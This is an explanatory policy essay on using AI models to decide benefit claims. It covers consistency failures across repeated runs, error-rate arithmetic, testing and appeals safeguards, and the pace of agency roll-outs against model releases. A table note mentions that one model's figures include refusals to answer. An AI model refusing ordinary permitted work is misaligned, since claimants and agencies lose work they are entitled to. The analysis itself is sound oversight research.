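Kelly and colleagues measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four, and those in a group differed only in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers estimated each model's chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all 16 right averaged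 85.8%.

This does not mean that 14% of an agency's decisions would be wrong. If a claim depends on one answer, the error rate is still about 3%. Consistency matters more when a claim depends on many answers. Suppose that the model has to read 16 items for each claim, such as payslips and rent records, that one mistake makes the decision wrong, and that it reads each item correctly 96.9% of the time, the average for the five best models on a single try. If errors are independent, the chance that all 16 readings are correct is:

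0.969^16 ≈ 0.60

About 400,000 decisions in every million would then be wrong. If errors clustered as strongly as they did in the study, the figure would be 142,000. The true number would probably fall between the two, because mistakes on 16 different documents are less likely to coincide than mistakes on one question asked repeatedly. Both figures may be too high for routine forms, since the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. However, applying benefit rules is often harder than counting mugs, which could make the figures too low.

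An error that appears in only some runs is also hard to investigate. If an official reruns a case after a complaint and gets the right answer, the official could easily conclude that the claimant had sent the wrong document the first time. To avoid this, the agency would have to keep the original output for every decision, along with the model's version and settings.

Agencies could look for unstable errors by asking the model the same question several times. The table applies the study's results to a million cases, each depending on one yes-or-no question that the model answers four times.

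| Model | Right every time | Mixed answers, which the check would catch | Wrong every time, which it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 975,000 | 4,000 | 21,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 938,000 | 32,000 | 30,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 915,000 | 38,000 | 47,000 |

GPT-6.2 Astra makes the fewest errors, but asking it the same question again reveals few of them, because if it gets a question wrong once, it nearly always gets it wrong on every attempt. The figures for Claude include some refusals to answer, which an agency would notice.

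Models from different companies often failed on the same question, which limits how much checking one model's answers with another would help. In one group of questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once. People may be a better check because they find different things difficult. They did best on questions about pictures, while misread images accounted for about three-quarters of the models' wrong answers. An agency with few human checkers might therefore assign them to scanned and handwritten documents first. Overall, though, people working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, a lower share than the best models.

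It is also harder to know how much testing a language model needs. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group, it usually failed on only one of the four questions and got the other three right all six times. A tester who has checked a rule in ordinary software for one single-parent case can usually expect it to work for another in the same circumstances. A language model might give a different answer because the payslip has a different layout.

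AI makes some warnings easier to get. An agency could run several thousand test claims through the system every night and compare the results with the previous day's. But warnings are useful only if someone acts on them, and officials did not act on the ones they had about Phoenix or Robodebt.

### Years of roll-out, months between models

VA chose its new health record system in 2017 and expects to finish introducing it in 2031, but AI models stay current for only months. Fable 5 was new in June 2026, and Kelly and colleagues had tested Fable 5.2 by November. Of the 18 models in their main comparison, 16 had come out since late July. The Department for Work and Pensions took about four years to extend its second Universal Credit system from part of one London borough to the whole country. If an agency rolled out an AI system at that pace and changed models every six months, it would use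 about eight models, and by the end its results from the first office would come from a model it had replaced years earlier.

To move through the stages faster, Vaintrob recommends standard contract terms for AI and letting agencies reuse each other's approvals. Vaintrob also argues that if AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that stays a fixed time behind will face a growing gap. Suppose the best models' score on some measure doubles every year and an agency is always two years behind. When the best models score 4, the agency's models score 1, and a year later the scores are 8 and 2. The gap has doubled from 3 to 6, although the best models still score four times as high.

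Some parts of a stage can't go faster, however good the model is. An agency can test a new model on 3,000 old claims in a day, but it may need months to find out whether people appeal against wrong refusals or whether reviewers have stopped reading the files. Phoenix's pay errors, for example, kept spreading for a year after the early results. An agency that cut its stages to a few weeks to keep up with new models would miss problems like that.

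The other response is to build capacity that does not depend on the model. Vaintrob wants safeguards that are easy to follow and keep working both as AI improves and in a crisis, because agencies under pressure drop burdensome ones. For benefit claims, these safeguards might include a set of test claims with agreed answers, an appeals process that can overturn decisions quickly, and enough caseworkers to process claims without AI. An agency could keep using the same test claims when the model changed, but would need to update them when the law changed.

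This second approach also makes it safer to move faster. An agency with good test claims and a working appeals process could try a new model in the offices that already use AI, without restarting the whole roll-out. It would have to build most of this capacity by working on claims, though it can learn to track versions and change suppliers through low-risk uses. Even then, staff may need time to adjust. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.
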